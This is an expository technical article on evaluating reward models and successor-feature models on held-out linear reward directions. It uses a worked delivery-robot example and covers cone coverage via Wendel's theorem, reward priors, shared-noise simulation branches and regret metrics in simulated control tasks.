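# Testing reward models on unseen objectives with held-out linear reward directions

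## Reward models, objectives and linear reward directions

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. The reward is easy to write by hand for a board game but not for a helpful answer or a comfortable car ride. In those cases developers train a reward model, a learned function that scores states, actions or responses. A reward model can score its training cases accurately and other cases badly, so anyone who relies on one needs a way to check it on objectives outside its training.

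One way to test a reward model on unseen objectives is to draw new weightings of a fixed set of features. The evaluator picks measurable quantities, such as speed and energy use, and gives them new weights, perhaps a high one for speed and a low one for energy use. Each weighting defines a new reward, and the evaluator checks whether the model still ranks the available actions or responses correctly. A weighting written as a vector w, usually of length one, is a linear reward direction. A direction not used in training is a held-out direction. Chen, Wang and Li (2026) ran a test of this kind on simulated control tasks in *Counterfactual Quotient Models*. Evaluators can easily generate thousands of new weightings, which makes the test attractive but also raises the question of what success on them shows about new tasks and conditions.

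### States, actions and values

Suppose a delivery robot is moving along a warehouse aisle at speed 1. Its *state* is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next, which here is just its speed. An *action* is a choice available to it in that state, and this robot has three. Coasting uses no energy and keeps the speed the same. Half throttle uses 2 units of energy and doubles the speed, up to a limit of 4. Full throttle uses 4 units and takes the robot straight to speed 4. The rules that determine the next state from the present state and action are the environment's *dynamics*. In most problems, the dynamics give only probabilities for the next state, and every quantity below becomes an average.

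A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The *discounted return* is the sum of all future rewards with later ones counted for less, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The *action value* Q(s, a) is the expected discounted return from taking action a in state s and then following a given policy, called the *continuation policy*. Action values are useful because always taking the action with the highest value does at least as well as following the continuation policy. In this example, the robot's run lasts two steps, γ is 0.5, and the continuation policy is half throttle.

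A *feature map* φ turns a state, a transition between states or a response into a vector of d numbers. For the robot, φ lists the speed and energy use of the latest step, so d is 2. A linear reward is the weighted sum w·φ. Its second weight is negative because using less energy is better. Doubling both weights doubles every value but doesn't change the ranking of the actions, so only the direction of w matters and evaluators can fix its length at one. For example, the hurried direction (0.8, −0.6) gives more weight to speed than the thrifty direction (0.6, −0.8), which penalizes energy use more.

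Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, call the linear form unrestrictive because a designer can always make the reward itself one of the features. That holds when the designer chooses φ after seeing the reward, but an evaluator who draws new weights over a fixed φ can't add features. For example, no weighting of speed and energy use gives a bonus for finishing the run under a set energy budget. Many real changes in objective still fit the form. Barreto and colleagues mention an animal that wants water more when thirsty and food more when hungry, and a producer whose production line is stable while the prices of its goods change, so that new prices give a new w.

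### Two kinds of model

People speak of "reward generalisation" for two different things, and the difference decides what a test result means.

A reward model supplies the reward. A perfect one for the hurried objective would score the robot's first step at 0.8 for coasting, 0.4 for half throttle and 0.8 for full throttle. Half throttle scores lowest, but whether it is the worst choice depends on the speed the robot carries into the next step, which the reward model does not predict. This limitation matters less with language models, because the usual reward model scores a complete response to a prompt and no later step needs predicting. Developers usually train such a model on pairs of responses that people have compared. The standard assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, is that a person prefers response y to y′ with probability σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where r is the reward and σ is an S-shaped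 function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

Some reward models are explicitly linear. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) describes a method that first generates a small set of reward features, then learns their weights from the preferences of a labeller, which can be a person or a language model. Because the reward depends only on the features, the method can show the labeller imagined trajectories, made by drawing feature values at random from their feasible ranges, without running the environment.

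A predictive model, by contrast, is a learned model of what follows from an action. It needs a reward before it can assign values to actions and rank them. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, use the term more narrowly, for a model that can simulate the future step by step. They distinguish it from "predictive representations", which store the answers to certain questions about the future in advance, making them faster but less flexible. Both are predictive models in the broader sense.

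*A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes direct from compositional methods. A direct method takes the state, action and reward as inputs and learns to output the value, so it must generalise from its training rewards to a held-out direction. A compositional method learns an intermediate quantity, then combines it with the reward. If it was trained without rewards, every direction is new to it, and the result depends on how well it learned the intermediate quantity.

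Chen and colleagues designed their test for predictive models. The evaluator supplies a new w and checks which first action ranks highest. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest counterpart for reward models. It models each person's preferences as a weighted sum of shared features, so a person from outside the training group corresponds to a new w. The method keeps the features fixed and estimates the weights from a few of the new person's own comparisons, so a wrong ranking can come from poor features or from a poor estimate of the weights. In Chen and colleagues' test, it can come only from poor features, because the evaluator supplies the weights.

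### One prediction for every weighting

Fix the continuation policy, the starting state s and the first action a, and write φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on for the features at successive steps. The action value under the reward w·φ is

Q(s, a; w) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

= E[w·φ₁ + γ w·φ₂ + γ² w·φ₃ + …]

= w · E[φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + …] = w · ψ(s, a),

where E stands for the expected value. The second line puts in the linear reward. The third moves w outside the expectation, as the same w multiplies every term. What remains, ψ(s, a), is the vector of *successor features*: the expected discounted sum of future features under the given policy. It does not contain w. Whoever has learned ψ once can get the value of any linear reward over those features with a single multiplication.

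For the robot, coasting gives features (1, 0) in the first step. Half throttle then doubles the speed and gives (2, 2), so ψ is (1, 0) + 0.5 × (2, 2) = (2, 1). The same calculation gives ψ for the other two actions.

| First action | Step 1 (speed, energy) | Step 2 (speed, energy) | ψ | Value, hurried | Value, thrifty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coast | (1, 0) | (2, 2) | (2, 1) | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Half throttle | (2, 2) | (4, 2) | (4, 3) | 1.4 | 0.0 |
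| Full throttle | (4, 4) | (4, 2) | (6, 5) | 1.8 | −0.4 |

The hurried weighting ranks full throttle first, half throttle second and coasting last, and the thrifty weighting reverses this order. Half throttle ranks last under the hurried weighting if only the first step's reward is counted. The six numbers in the ψ column are enough to compute the rankings for both weightings, and for any other weighting of speed and energy.

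Suppose a model has learned ψ correctly except that it puts the energy total for full throttle at 6 instead of 5. Under the thrifty weighting, the value of full throttle falls from −0.4 to −1.2, and the ranking does not change. Under the hurried weighting, the value falls by less, from 1.8 to 1.2, but half throttle now ranks first, so the model picks the wrong action. An evaluator who tried only the thrifty direction would have missed the mistake. Chen and colleagues use the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality to show that if the predicted ψ is within distance δ of the true one, the value is off by at most δ for every w of length one, whether or not that w was used in training. Whether an error of that size changes the chosen action depends on how far apart the actions' values are.

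The identity also requires a fixed policy. If the robot coasts in the second step instead of using half throttle, the three vectors become (1.5, 0), (3, 2) and (6, 4). The thrifty values are then 0.9, 0.2 and 0.4, so full throttle now ranks above half throttle, although neither the weights nor the robot has changed. This is a problem because a new reward usually has a different best policy. Barreto and colleagues addressed this in the 2016 paper by storing successor features for several policies, computing the value of each action under each policy with the new w, and taking the action with the highest value under any of them. If the stored predictions are exact, the resulting behaviour is at least as good as every stored policy, though it may not be the best possible.

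Dayan (1993) introduced the idea in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, proposing to describe a state by what tends to come after it. His successor representation lists, for each state, the expected discounted number of future visits to every other state. It is the special case of ψ in which each state has its own feature and w lists the states' rewards. Carvalho and colleagues explain that a stored action value mixes the dynamics with the reward, so when the reward changes in one place, many stored values become wrong and the system must relearn them. The successor representation separates the dynamics from the reward, which suits tasks with the same dynamics and different rewards. Barreto and colleagues extended it to arbitrary features and continuous states and named the result successor features, while noting that the decomposition had already appeared in other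 work under other names. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) still starts from the same identity.

Barreto and colleagues also ran an early test on objectives left out of training. A simulated two-joint arm had to reach one of 12 target positions, and the agent trained on only 4 of them. As training went on, its return rose on the other 8 as well. The features were the negated distances to all 12 targets, so the successor features covered the unseen targets from the beginning. The unseen tasks only required new weightings of these features, which is much easier than a task that requires a feature missing from the set.

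### New objectives and new inputs

An *objective shift* is a change in what earns reward, with inputs and environment unchanged. An *input shift* is a change in the states, prompts or responses that the model has to score. The warehouse manager going from hurried to thrifty is an objective shift, and the table above still works for it. If the robot arrives at speed 3 and its model was trained only on speeds 1, 2 and 4, that is an input shift, which trying a new w does not test. The dynamics can change too. On thick carpet, where half throttle no longer doubles the speed, the table's vectors for coasting and half throttle would be wrong, and so would nearly every value computed from them.

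Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robust Successor Features* that methods for new rewards typically assume shared dynamics, while methods for uncertain dynamics typically assume a fixed reward. The derivation above implicitly assumes shared dynamics, because E is an average over futures and changes when the dynamics change.

Researchers can also keep the objective fixed and change the environment. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) reports such a test in the racing game Gran Turismo 7. The researchers learned a reward for fast driving from preferences about laps on one track, Sarthe, and then used it to train an agent on another, Maggiore, which they chose for its complex corners and changes of elevation. Reward models trained with the paper's own loss function, Soft-TAC, gave average lap times 0.4 seconds faster than the game's default reward and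 1.4 seconds faster than reward models trained with the usual cross-entropy loss. The learned reward therefore carried over to a new track, but how well depended on the training method. Chen and colleagues instead kept the physics and drew new weights, and they warn against reading their scores as evidence that the model can solve the control tasks from which the physics came.

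## Choosing which directions to hold out

The meaning of a score depends on how the evaluator splits the directions, because a direction can be missing from the training set and still be easy. Suppose the delivery robot's model has trained on the hurried weighting (0.8, −0.6) and the thrifty weighting (0.6, −0.8). The weighting halfway between them, about (0.71, −0.71), is new but only blends the two training objectives. The weighting (0.71, 0.71) is also new, and it rewards the robot for using energy, which neither training objective does. An evaluator who counts both as "unseen" and averages the results gets a number that is hard to interpret.

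### Hull, span and cone

Ingebrand, Thorpe and Topcu (2025), in *Function Encoders*, sort new tasks by their geometric relation to the training tasks. They treat each task as a function, for instance the function from a robot's present state and action to its next state. Given training functions f₁, …, fₙ, they look at weighted sums α₁f₁ + … + αₙfₙ and distinguish three cases:

- The new function is inside the *convex hull* if it equals such a sum with no negative weights and with weights that add up to 1. It is then a weighted average of the training functions.
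- It is inside the *span* if it equals such a sum with weights of any size and either sign. It can then be much larger than every training function, or the reverse of one.
- It is outside the span if no choice of weights reproduces it.

In their experiments, a model receives example inputs and outputs of a new function and has to predict its outputs for other inputs. Their method, the function encoder, learns a set of basis functions in training, then represents each new function as a weighted sum of them, using least squares to find the weights. They compared it with models that lack this structure, including a transformer, an autoencoder (which compresses the examples into a short code) and MAML (which fine-tunes a network on the examples).

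Inside the hull, many methods did reasonably well. After training on quadratics ax² + bx + c with coefficients between −3 and 3, several models were moderately accurate on new quadratics from the same range. Another experiment used a simulated four-legged robot whose limb lengths and motor strength varied between 0.5 and 1 times their defaults. The function encoder predicted the robot's movements best for new settings in that range, but the transformer and MAML came close. For two image datasets, CIFAR-100 and 7-Scenes, the "hull" case used new images from the training classes or scenes, which is an input shift because the function to be learned stays the same.

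The methods' results differed much more in the span. When the quadratics' coefficients ranged from −20 to 20, only the function encoder with least squares kept its error low. The auto encoder kept producing functions of the size it had trained on. For the robot, the researchers built synthetic dynamics by taking weighted sums of simulated ones. The function encoder was clearly the best here, and MAML failed, although it had done well inside the hull. There was no ready way to test this case with the image datasets.

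The researchers tried cubics, which lie outside the span. A function encoder with three basis functions could return only the best-fitting quadratic. With 100 basis functions it approximated the cubic reasonably well, because least squares could use the 97 functions that training had left unconstrained. On robots 1.5 to 2 times the default size, the auto encoder was briefly the best method early in training and then got worse, since the training loss does not measure accuracy outside the span. On ten CIFAR classes left out of training, the function encoder did about as well as Siamese networks, which classify an image by its similarity to labelled examples.

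The function encoder's success in the span is partly built in, because least squares can reproduce any function in the span of the encoder's basis functions. The other models' failures are more informative, because they show that good results inside the hull are weak evidence of good results in the rest of the span. Similarly, for rewards, compositional methods that learn ψ are linear in w by construction, while direct methods have to learn this linearity from their training directions.

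For rewards, though, the hull is too small. The average of two different vectors of length one is always shorter than one, so no new unit direction lies in the hull of the others. For example, the average of the hurried and thrifty weightings is (0.7, −0.7), with length 0.99. Stretching it to length one moves it out of the hull but leaves every ranking unchanged. We should therefore use the *cone*, which contains all weighted sums of the training directions with no negative weights, whatever the weights add up to. Negative weights stay excluded because multiplying a direction by a negative number reverses its ranking.

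### Recovering every direction from a few

For a fixed continuation policy, a small number of directions settles all the others. Chen and colleagues call this result dual recovery. Let w₁, …, w_d be linearly independent directions in a space of d features, and suppose a model gives the exact action value for each of them. Because the directions are independent and there are d of them, any weighting w equals c₁w₁ + … + c_d w_d for exactly one choice of the numbers c₁, …, c_d. Then

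Q(s, a; w) = w · ψ(s, a)

= (c₁w₁ + … + c_d w_d) · ψ(s, a)

= c₁Q(s, a; w₁) + … + c_d Q(s, a; w_d).

The d known values therefore determine both ψ and the value for every w. For coasting, the robot's values were 1.0 under the hurried weighting and 0.4 under the thrifty one. Writing ψ as (x, y) gives the equations 0.8x − 0.6y = 1.0 and 0.6x − 0.8y = 0.4. Their only solution is x = 2 and y = 1, which is the ψ computed from the robot's movements in section 1.

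A learned model's values are never exact, so the position of the new direction matters again. Suppose the model puts the values of coasting at 1.1 and 0.3, each off by 0.1. The halfway direction is about 0.505 times the hurried direction plus 0.505 times the thrifty one, so errors of that size give a combined error of at most 0.101. The direction (0.71, 0.71) is 3.54 times the hurried direction *minus* 3.54 times the thrifty one, and here the combined error is 0.71, seven times the size of either original error.

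This amplification is severe because the two training directions are only 16 degrees apart. If they were perpendicular, errors of 0.1 on each could combine to at most 0.14 for any unit weighting. An evaluator who wants to know how much a model can learn from a few objectives should therefore spread the training directions out. Bunching them together makes the test harder.

### How much of the space 32 random directions cover

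Chen and colleagues used 32 random unit directions to train the models in their comparison that learn from rewards, and held out 16 others for evaluation. They did this for four simulated bodies: Cartpole (5 features), Reacher (6), Cheetah (17) and Walker (24). The calculation below assumes that every direction was equally likely.

In a space with d dimensions, d random directions are linearly independent with probability one. The 32 training directions therefore span the space for each of the four bodies, since each space has at most 24 dimensions. By dual recovery, a model with exact values for the training directions would also have exact values for the 16 held-out directions. Chen and colleagues say this is why a model trained directly on rewards was competitive on three of the four bodies, and they warn that using 32 training directions may make the test easy for such models.

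Covering the space with the cone is harder. The cone misses part of the space exactly when all the training directions lie on one side of some plane through the origin, because sums without negative weights then stay on that side. (In more than three dimensions, "plane" means a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space.) Wendel's theorem, a 1962 result in geometric probability, gives the chance of this for n random directions:

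P(n, d) = [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d−1)] / 2ⁿ⁻¹

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of m.

The proof counts the ways to reverse some of the n directions so that all of them lie on one side of a plane through the origin. Each direction can be kept or reversed, which gives 2ⁿ choices. These are equally likely under a uniform draw because a direction and its reverse have the same probability. The n planes through the origin perpendicular to the directions cut the space into regions, and within a region, the same directions have a positive dot product with every point u. Reversing the directions with a negative product puts all n on the same side as u, so each region corresponds to one such choice. A standard count gives 2[C(n−1, 0) + … + C(n−1, d−1)] regions, and dividing by 2ⁿ gives the formula. For three directions in a flat plane, the formula gives (1 +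 2)/4, or 3/4, which is the known chance that three random points on a circle fit in a half circle.

P(n, d) is also the chance of getting fewer than d heads in n − 1 tosses of a fair coin. For 32 directions there are 31 tosses, so the denominator is 2³¹ = 2,147,483,648.

| Body | d | C(31, 0) + … + C(31, d−1) | Chance that the cone misses part of the space | Chance that a new direction is outside the cone |
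|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 5 | 36,457 | 0.00002 | 0.00001 |
| Reacher | 6 | 206,368 | 0.0001 | 0.00006 |
| Cheetah | 17 | 1,374,282,019 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Walker | 24 | 2,143,911,424 | 0.998 | 0.996 |

The last column uses the same theorem with one more direction. A new direction w lies outside the cone exactly when some plane has all 32 training directions on one side and w on the other. This means the 32 directions and −w are all on the same side. Since −w has the same distribution as w, the chance that w lies outside the cone is P(33, d).

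The same 32/16 split is therefore harder for some bodies than for others. For Cartpole and Reacher, nearly every held-out direction is a blend of training directions. For Cheetah, about 9 of the 16 lie outside the cone on average, and for Walker nearly all do. If a model trained on rewards scores lower on Walker than on Cartpole, the harder split may be part of the reason, along with the harder physics. This doesn't apply to models that learn ψ without seeing any reward, because they have no training directions.

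The cone of 2d random training directions covers the whole space half the time. Walker would need 48 directions for an even chance of coverage and nearly 70 for a 99% chance. It is more efficient to train on d independent directions and their d reverses, also 48 for Walker, because their cone always covers the whole space.

### When the policy has to change with the reward

Dual recovery requires the continuation policy to stay fixed. Many methods instead look for the best policy for each new reward, and for those methods, having training directions that span the space is not enough.

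Suppose a system has two features and three possible policies. Over a whole run, policy A collects feature totals of (1, 0), policy B collects (0, 1), and policy C collects (0.8, 0.8). A policy's return under a weighting w is the dot product of w and its totals. Under the weighting (1, 0), the policies earn 1, 0 and 0.8, so training finds A, and under (0, 1) they earn 0, 1 and 0.8, so training finds B. These two directions span the space, and the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71) lies in the middle of their cone. On the diagonal, C earns 1.13, while A, B and every random mixture of the two earn 0.71. A system that has learned only A and B therefore loses more than a third of the best possible return.

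The reason is that a fixed policy's value is linear in w but the best achievable value is not. It is the largest of several linear functions,

V*(w) = max over policies π of w · ψ(π),

where ψ(π) is the policy's vector of feature totals. As w turns from one axis to the other, the largest term changes from A to C and then to B. Exact values of A and B for every w would still leave C unknown.

The training values do limit the best return for directions inside the cone. The diagonal weights each axis by 0.71, and no policy can earn more on a sum of two rewards than the sum of the best returns on each. So the best return on the diagonal is at most 0.71 × 1 + 0.71 × 1, or about 1.41. It is at least 0.71, because A earns that, and the true value is 1.13. Outside the cone, the training values give no upper limit, which is a second reason to record which held-out directions are inside it.

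More training directions would help. Policy C is best for every direction between 14 and 76 degrees from the first axis, which is 17% of the circle. The chance that 32 random directions all miss this range is about 1 in 400. With more features, a policy may be best for only a tiny share of directions, so even a large training set can miss it. On the diagonal, Barreto and colleagues' rule for combining stored policies guarantees only the 0.71 that A and B already earn there.

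### Random and structured splits

The simplest way to split the directions is to draw them all from one distribution and hold some out at random. The score on the held-out directions then estimates how well the model would do on further draws from that distribution. This is the right estimate if the objectives the model is used for will resemble those in training.

A random split is more informative when the evaluator sorts the held-out directions by whether they lie inside the cone of the training directions. For each held-out w, non-negative least squares finds the weighted sum of training directions, with no negative weights, that is closest to w. If the distance between them is zero, w is inside the cone. The evaluator can then report a separate score for each group. With few features and many training directions, a random split will leave no held-out directions outside the cone, so the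 evaluator has to choose some deliberately.

One way to do this is to give a feature zero weight in every training direction and nonzero weight in every held-out direction. The held-out directions are then outside the span of the training directions, so dual recovery no longer applies. If the robot's model trains only on rewards for speed, its training values carry no information about the energy total. The model might still rank actions well if speed and energy use are correlated, as they are for this robot, whose faster actions use more energy. The evaluator should therefore check how strongly the missing feature correlates with the others before drawing conclusions from a good score.

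Holding out weightings that lie outside the span of the training weightings makes the test hard only for a model that learns from rewards. In Barreto and colleagues' simulated-arm experiment, the weightings for the unseen targets lay outside that span, but the successor features already covered those targets.

If the training directions all lie on one side of a plane, reversing their signs produces held-out directions that are inside the span but outside the cone. For example, the training directions might all reward speed, while the held-out directions all penalise it. With a fixed policy, reversing w reverses the ranking of actions, so the best action under −w is the worst under w. A model that has learned to pick out the best action but confuses the others will do badly on the reversed directions. If the evaluator instead reverses some of 32 random directions in 5 dimensions, the reversed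 directions are almost certainly inside the cone already.

Reversal is even harder when the policy must be optimised. Data from agents that hurry may contain very little slow movement, so the model has few examples of good behaviour under the reversed reward.

### Rescaling the features

Drawing directions uniformly treats one unit of each feature as equally important, but units are often arbitrary. If the robot's energy feature is in joules instead of kilojoules, its numbers are a thousand times larger, and a randomly drawn direction will nearly always rank actions by energy alone. A thousand held-out directions would then amount to two objectives, using more energy and using less.

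*Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly* (Ollivier, 2025) derives a way of drawing weights that removes this problem. The paper is about zero-shot reinforcement learning, where a system has to produce a good policy for a new reward without further training. The weights come from a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance C⁻¹, where C = E[φφᵀ] is the matrix of average products of pairs of features over the states in the data. If energy has a typical size of 1000 and speed a typical size of 1, and the two are uncorrelated, the energy weight will typically be a thousand times smaller, so both contribute equally to the reward. Doubling the energy values halves the typical energy weight, so the distribution of rewards doesn't change. The evaluator can still scale each weighting to length one afterwards, since this doesn't affect rankings.

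This correction gives large weights to features that barely vary, some of which may be mostly noise. It may also equalise the wrong quantity, because a feature that varies a great deal between states but hardly depends on the action has little effect on the ranking. For a ranking test, it makes more sense to compute C from the differences in ψ between actions in the same state.

Rescaling changes which directions are typical, but not whether a given reward lies in the cone. A change of units applies the same linear transformation to every weight vector, so a weighted sum of training directions remains a sum with the same weights. The Wendel figures do not depend on units either, because the proof requires only that a direction and its reverse be equally likely.

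### The assumed distribution of objectives

Every way of drawing directions is an assumption about which objectives will matter. Ollivier describes several such assumptions as priors, meaning probability distributions over rewards:

- *White noise* gives every state its own independent reward.
- The *Dirichlet prior* makes rewards similar in states that follow one another.
- *Goal-reaching* rewards a single randomly chosen state.
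- *Scattered* rewards put random positive or negative weights on several chosen states.

Each prior implies a different distribution of weights. A general reward has to be approximated by a weighting of the available features, and the later comparison with the tasks' own rewards covers the approximation error. Ollivier proves that if rewards are white noise, the best-fitting weights follow the normal distribution with covariance C⁻¹ described above. Under the goal-reaching prior, the weights are C⁻¹φ(s*), where s* is the goal state. These directions depend on the features of states that occur, and they may leave large parts of the sphere empty. With suitable scaling, scattered rewards approach white noise as the number of chosen states grows.

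The prior also determines which model looks best. Ollivier considers a system that can jump directly to any state but can store only one feature of the reward. Under a white-noise prior, the best feature is nonzero at only two states, so the system compares the rewards there and goes to the better state. The same holds for the Dirichlet prior and any other Gaussian prior. This system has the highest average return possible with one feature, but it fails whenever the only reward is at a third state. Ollivier suggests training on a mixture of priors, but says it is unclear how far this would help. An evaluator can at least draw a separate held-out set from each prior and report the scores side by side, since a pooled average could hide this kind of failure.

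A different objection to uniform directions comes from Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026), in *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling*. They argue that with many features, most random weightings barely distinguish between the things an agent can actually do. For weightings drawn uniformly from the unit sphere, they prove that the variance of returns across policies is on average

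(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_d) / d,

where the λs are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix of the policies' feature totals, and their sum is the total variance of those totals. Policies A, B and C have a total variance of 0.37. With two features, their returns under a random weighting have a typical spread of √(0.37/2), or 0.43. Adding 48 features that are the same for all three policies reduces this to √(0.37/50), or 0.09.

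The correct rankings stay the same, because they still depend only on the relative weights of the first two features. But the gaps between policies shrink, while any errors the model makes on the other 48 features do not. On such directions, a model can therefore pick the wrong policy because of small errors on features that no policy affects.

Bendib and colleagues derive training directions from recorded behaviour. They cut random stretches out of the recorded runs, sum the discounted features along each stretch, and scale the resulting vector to length one. They then fit a smooth distribution to these vectors and sample training directions from it. On three simulated walking bodies with 50 learned features, this raised performance on new tasks by 20% on average. It beat uniform sampling in 13 of 15 comparisons and roughly matched it in the other two. When the number of features rose to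 750 and 1000, systems trained on uniform directions failed almost completely on two of the bodies, while the new method stayed fairly stable. Mixing uniform directions back in made almost every method worse.

These results show that training on uniform directions is a poor way to prepare a model for tasks that people design, such as walking, running and flipping. Whether uniform directions are also a poor way to *test* a model depends on what the evaluator wants to find out. Bendib and colleagues acknowledge that their distribution will underrepresent behaviour that is possible but rare in the recordings, so a held-out set drawn from it would seldom include objectives that call for such behaviour.

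Another risk arises when the features are hand-written quantities that are never negative, because scaling their totals to length one then gives weights that are never negative. The delivery robot's three feature totals, (2, 1), (4, 3) and (6, 5), become (0.89, 0.45), (0.80, 0.60) and (0.77, 0.64). All three weightings reward the robot for using energy, and this procedure could not produce either the hurried or the thrifty objective. Subtracting the average total before scaling produces weights of both signs, but for this robot it gives only (0.71, 0.71) and its reverse, because speed and energy rise together in its recorded behaviour. The evaluator therefore has to supply any objective that trades one against the other.

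## Running and scoring the test on simulated control tasks

All the results below come from one paper by Chen and colleagues, who designed both the test and the model that does best in it. The experiment is still a useful example because an evaluator can follow it from the choice of simulated bodies to the final scores.

### A model of differences between actions

Their model, the Counterfactual Quotient Model, predicts only how the consequences of the available actions differ. For the delivery robot, the successor features of coasting, half throttle and full throttle were (2, 1), (4, 3) and (6, 5), which average (4, 3). Subtracting this average leaves (−2, −2), (0, 0) and (2, 2), which are the *effects* of the actions, written κ(s, a). Under the hurried weighting (0.8, −0.6), the effects are worth −0.4, 0 and 0.4. These are the action values from section 1 (1.0, 1.4 and 1.8), each minus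 1.4, so the ranking and the gaps are the same.

The subtraction helps when much of the future doesn't depend on the action. Suppose the robot's features also include the temperature at 64 points in the warehouse. If a model has to predict the whole future, most of its training error will come from the temperatures, so training will mostly improve those predictions. The effects don't include the temperatures, because the temperatures are the same after every action. "Quotient" is the mathematical term for treating things as equal when they differ only in some specified way. Here, two predictions count as equal if they differ by the same amount for every action.

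During training, the simulator runs two actions from the same state, and the model learns to match the difference between the resulting feature totals, without using any reward. When the evaluator later supplies a weighting w, the model's score for action a in state s is w·κ(s, a).

### Building the test

The four bodies come from a standard collection of simulated control problems, described in *DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018). Cartpole is a cart with a pole hinged to it, Reacher is a two-link arm, and Cheetah and Walker are two-legged bodies that move in a vertical plane. An action is one number for Cartpole, two for Reacher and six for each of the others. Chen and colleagues use the bodies' standard observations as features. Tassa and colleagues list 7 observations for Reacher rather than 6, so anyone reporting such a test should name the features and the software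 version.

Chen and colleagues then add a 64-dimensional random process that, like the warehouse temperatures, no action affects. Cartpole now has 64 dimensions of noise and 5 that actions can influence. *dm_control* (2020), a later description of the same collection, asks users not to modify these bodies so that results stay comparable. Scores from the noisy version therefore can't be compared with published scores from the standard one.

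The test needs a short list of candidate actions to rank, and Chen and colleagues use three for Cartpole and five for the other bodies. Five is very few for Walker, which has six controls and therefore 64 combinations even if each control is only set to one extreme or the other. The test covers only choices among the candidates, and a much better action may be outside the list. The choice of candidates also affects the test's difficulty, since similar ones produce near ties.

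The simulator copies each starting state once per candidate action. Each copy, or *branch*, starts with its candidate action and runs for 12 steps, with later actions drawn uniformly at random. All branches use the same random numbers, so they have the same noise and later actions and differ only in the first action. The evaluator adds up the discounted features along each branch and stores the total.

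Twelve steps is short compared with the 1,000 of a standard episode. Always taking the action with the highest value does at least as well as the continuation policy (Section 1), but here that policy is random behaviour, so this guarantee is weak.

Chen and colleagues use 32 directions for training and 16 for evaluation. A candidate's true value under a direction w is the dot product of w with the total for that candidate's branch, and the candidate with the highest value is the correct answer. They repeat the experiment with five random seeds, each with 20,000 training states and 4,000 test states. The test for each seed therefore has 4,000 × 16 = 64,000 questions. Each question is to pick the best candidate in one state under one reward. Adding directions requires no more simulation because the stored totals give the answer for any w, so an evaluator could use a thousand held-out directions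 with almost the same amount of compute.

### How shared noise affects the labels

Suppose the outcome of action a is C + Eₐ, where C is noise unrelated to the action and Eₐ is the part that depends on it. If two branches share the same C, it drops out of their difference:

Var(Yₐ − Y_b) = Var(Eₐ − E_b).

If each branch draws its own C, the noise of both remains:

Var(Yₐ − Y_b) = 2 Var(C) + Var(Eₐ − E_b).

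With Var(C) = 100 and Var(Eₐ − E_b) = 1, the variance of the measured difference is 1 with shared noise and 201 without it. The evaluator would therefore need 201 times as many pairs of branches without shared noise to measure the difference as precisely.

This works so well because the noise adds the same amount to every branch. The benefit shrinks when noise and action interact, meaning that the effect of an action depends on the noise. *Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) studies this for training policies rather than for ranking actions under new rewards. It compares groups of m trajectories that share noise with groups that don't. Sharing is guaranteed to reduce the variance of the training signal if the spread of the noise's common effect is at least 1 + √(m + 4) times the spread of the interaction, or about 3.8 times for groups of four. In a browser game with random obstacles,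 agents trained with shared noise collided with 3.3% of obstacles, against 7.3% for agents trained with independent noise, though the 7.3% figure varied far more between runs.

Interaction also makes "the best action" ambiguous. A single branch per action shows which action was best under one draw of the noise, while an action value is an average over all draws. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) illustrates the difference with a boat in a hidden current. A uniform current pushes the boat equally on every heading, so changing heading has the same effect in any current. But if a worn motor delivers only a fraction of each command, the effect of a larger command depends on the wear.

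Suppose action A returns 3 or −1 with equal probability and action B always returns 0. A is better on average, but B wins in half the draws. A perfect model of the averages always chooses A, so it scores only 50% against labels from single draws. The score can be even lower. In *Counterfactual World Models*, a planner that had access to the true simulator but not the actual disturbance found the action that would have reached the goal in only 14–23% of cases, while a model that used the observed outcome to correct its predictions found it in 35–69%.

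An evaluator can avoid the problem by averaging each branch over many draws before picking the best action. If that takes too much compute, the evaluator can roughly estimate the ceiling by labelling the same states twice with fresh noise and counting how often the labels agree. This check is most useful for a body like Walker, where small changes in when a foot lands can alter all the motion that follows.

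Cloned branches are easy to make in a simulator but generally impossible on a physical robot, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Recorded data can't replace them, because a recording shows the result of only one action for each state and draw of the noise. *Counterfactual World Models* proves that without further assumptions, no amount of such data determines what another action would have done under the same noise. Average action values are easier to estimate from recordings, provided the data cover all the candidate actions and no hidden factor influenced both the choice of action and the outcome.

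### Accuracy, regret and effect error

*Action accuracy* is the share of questions on which the model's top-ranked action is correct. It counts all mistakes equally, which can mislead, as the delivery robot example shows. The table gives the robot's action values under the hurried weighting and under a more balanced one, where the three actions nearly tie.

| Direction | Coast | Half throttle | Full throttle |
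|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried (0.8, −0.6) | 1.00 | 1.40 | 1.80 |
| Balanced (0.72, −0.69) | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.87 |

Suppose one model answers correctly under the hurried weighting but chooses half throttle under the balanced one. It loses 0.06, an average of 0.03 over the two questions. Another model answers correctly under the balanced weighting but chooses to coast under the hurried one. It loses 0.80, an average of 0.40. Both have an accuracy of 50%, although the second model's loss is about 13 times as large.

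*Regret* is the value lost by taking the model's choice instead of the best candidate. Chen and colleagues divide the average regret by the standard deviation of the true values over all states, actions and directions:

normalised regret = average of [Q(s, a*; w) − Q(s, â; w)] / standard deviation of Q(s, a; w),

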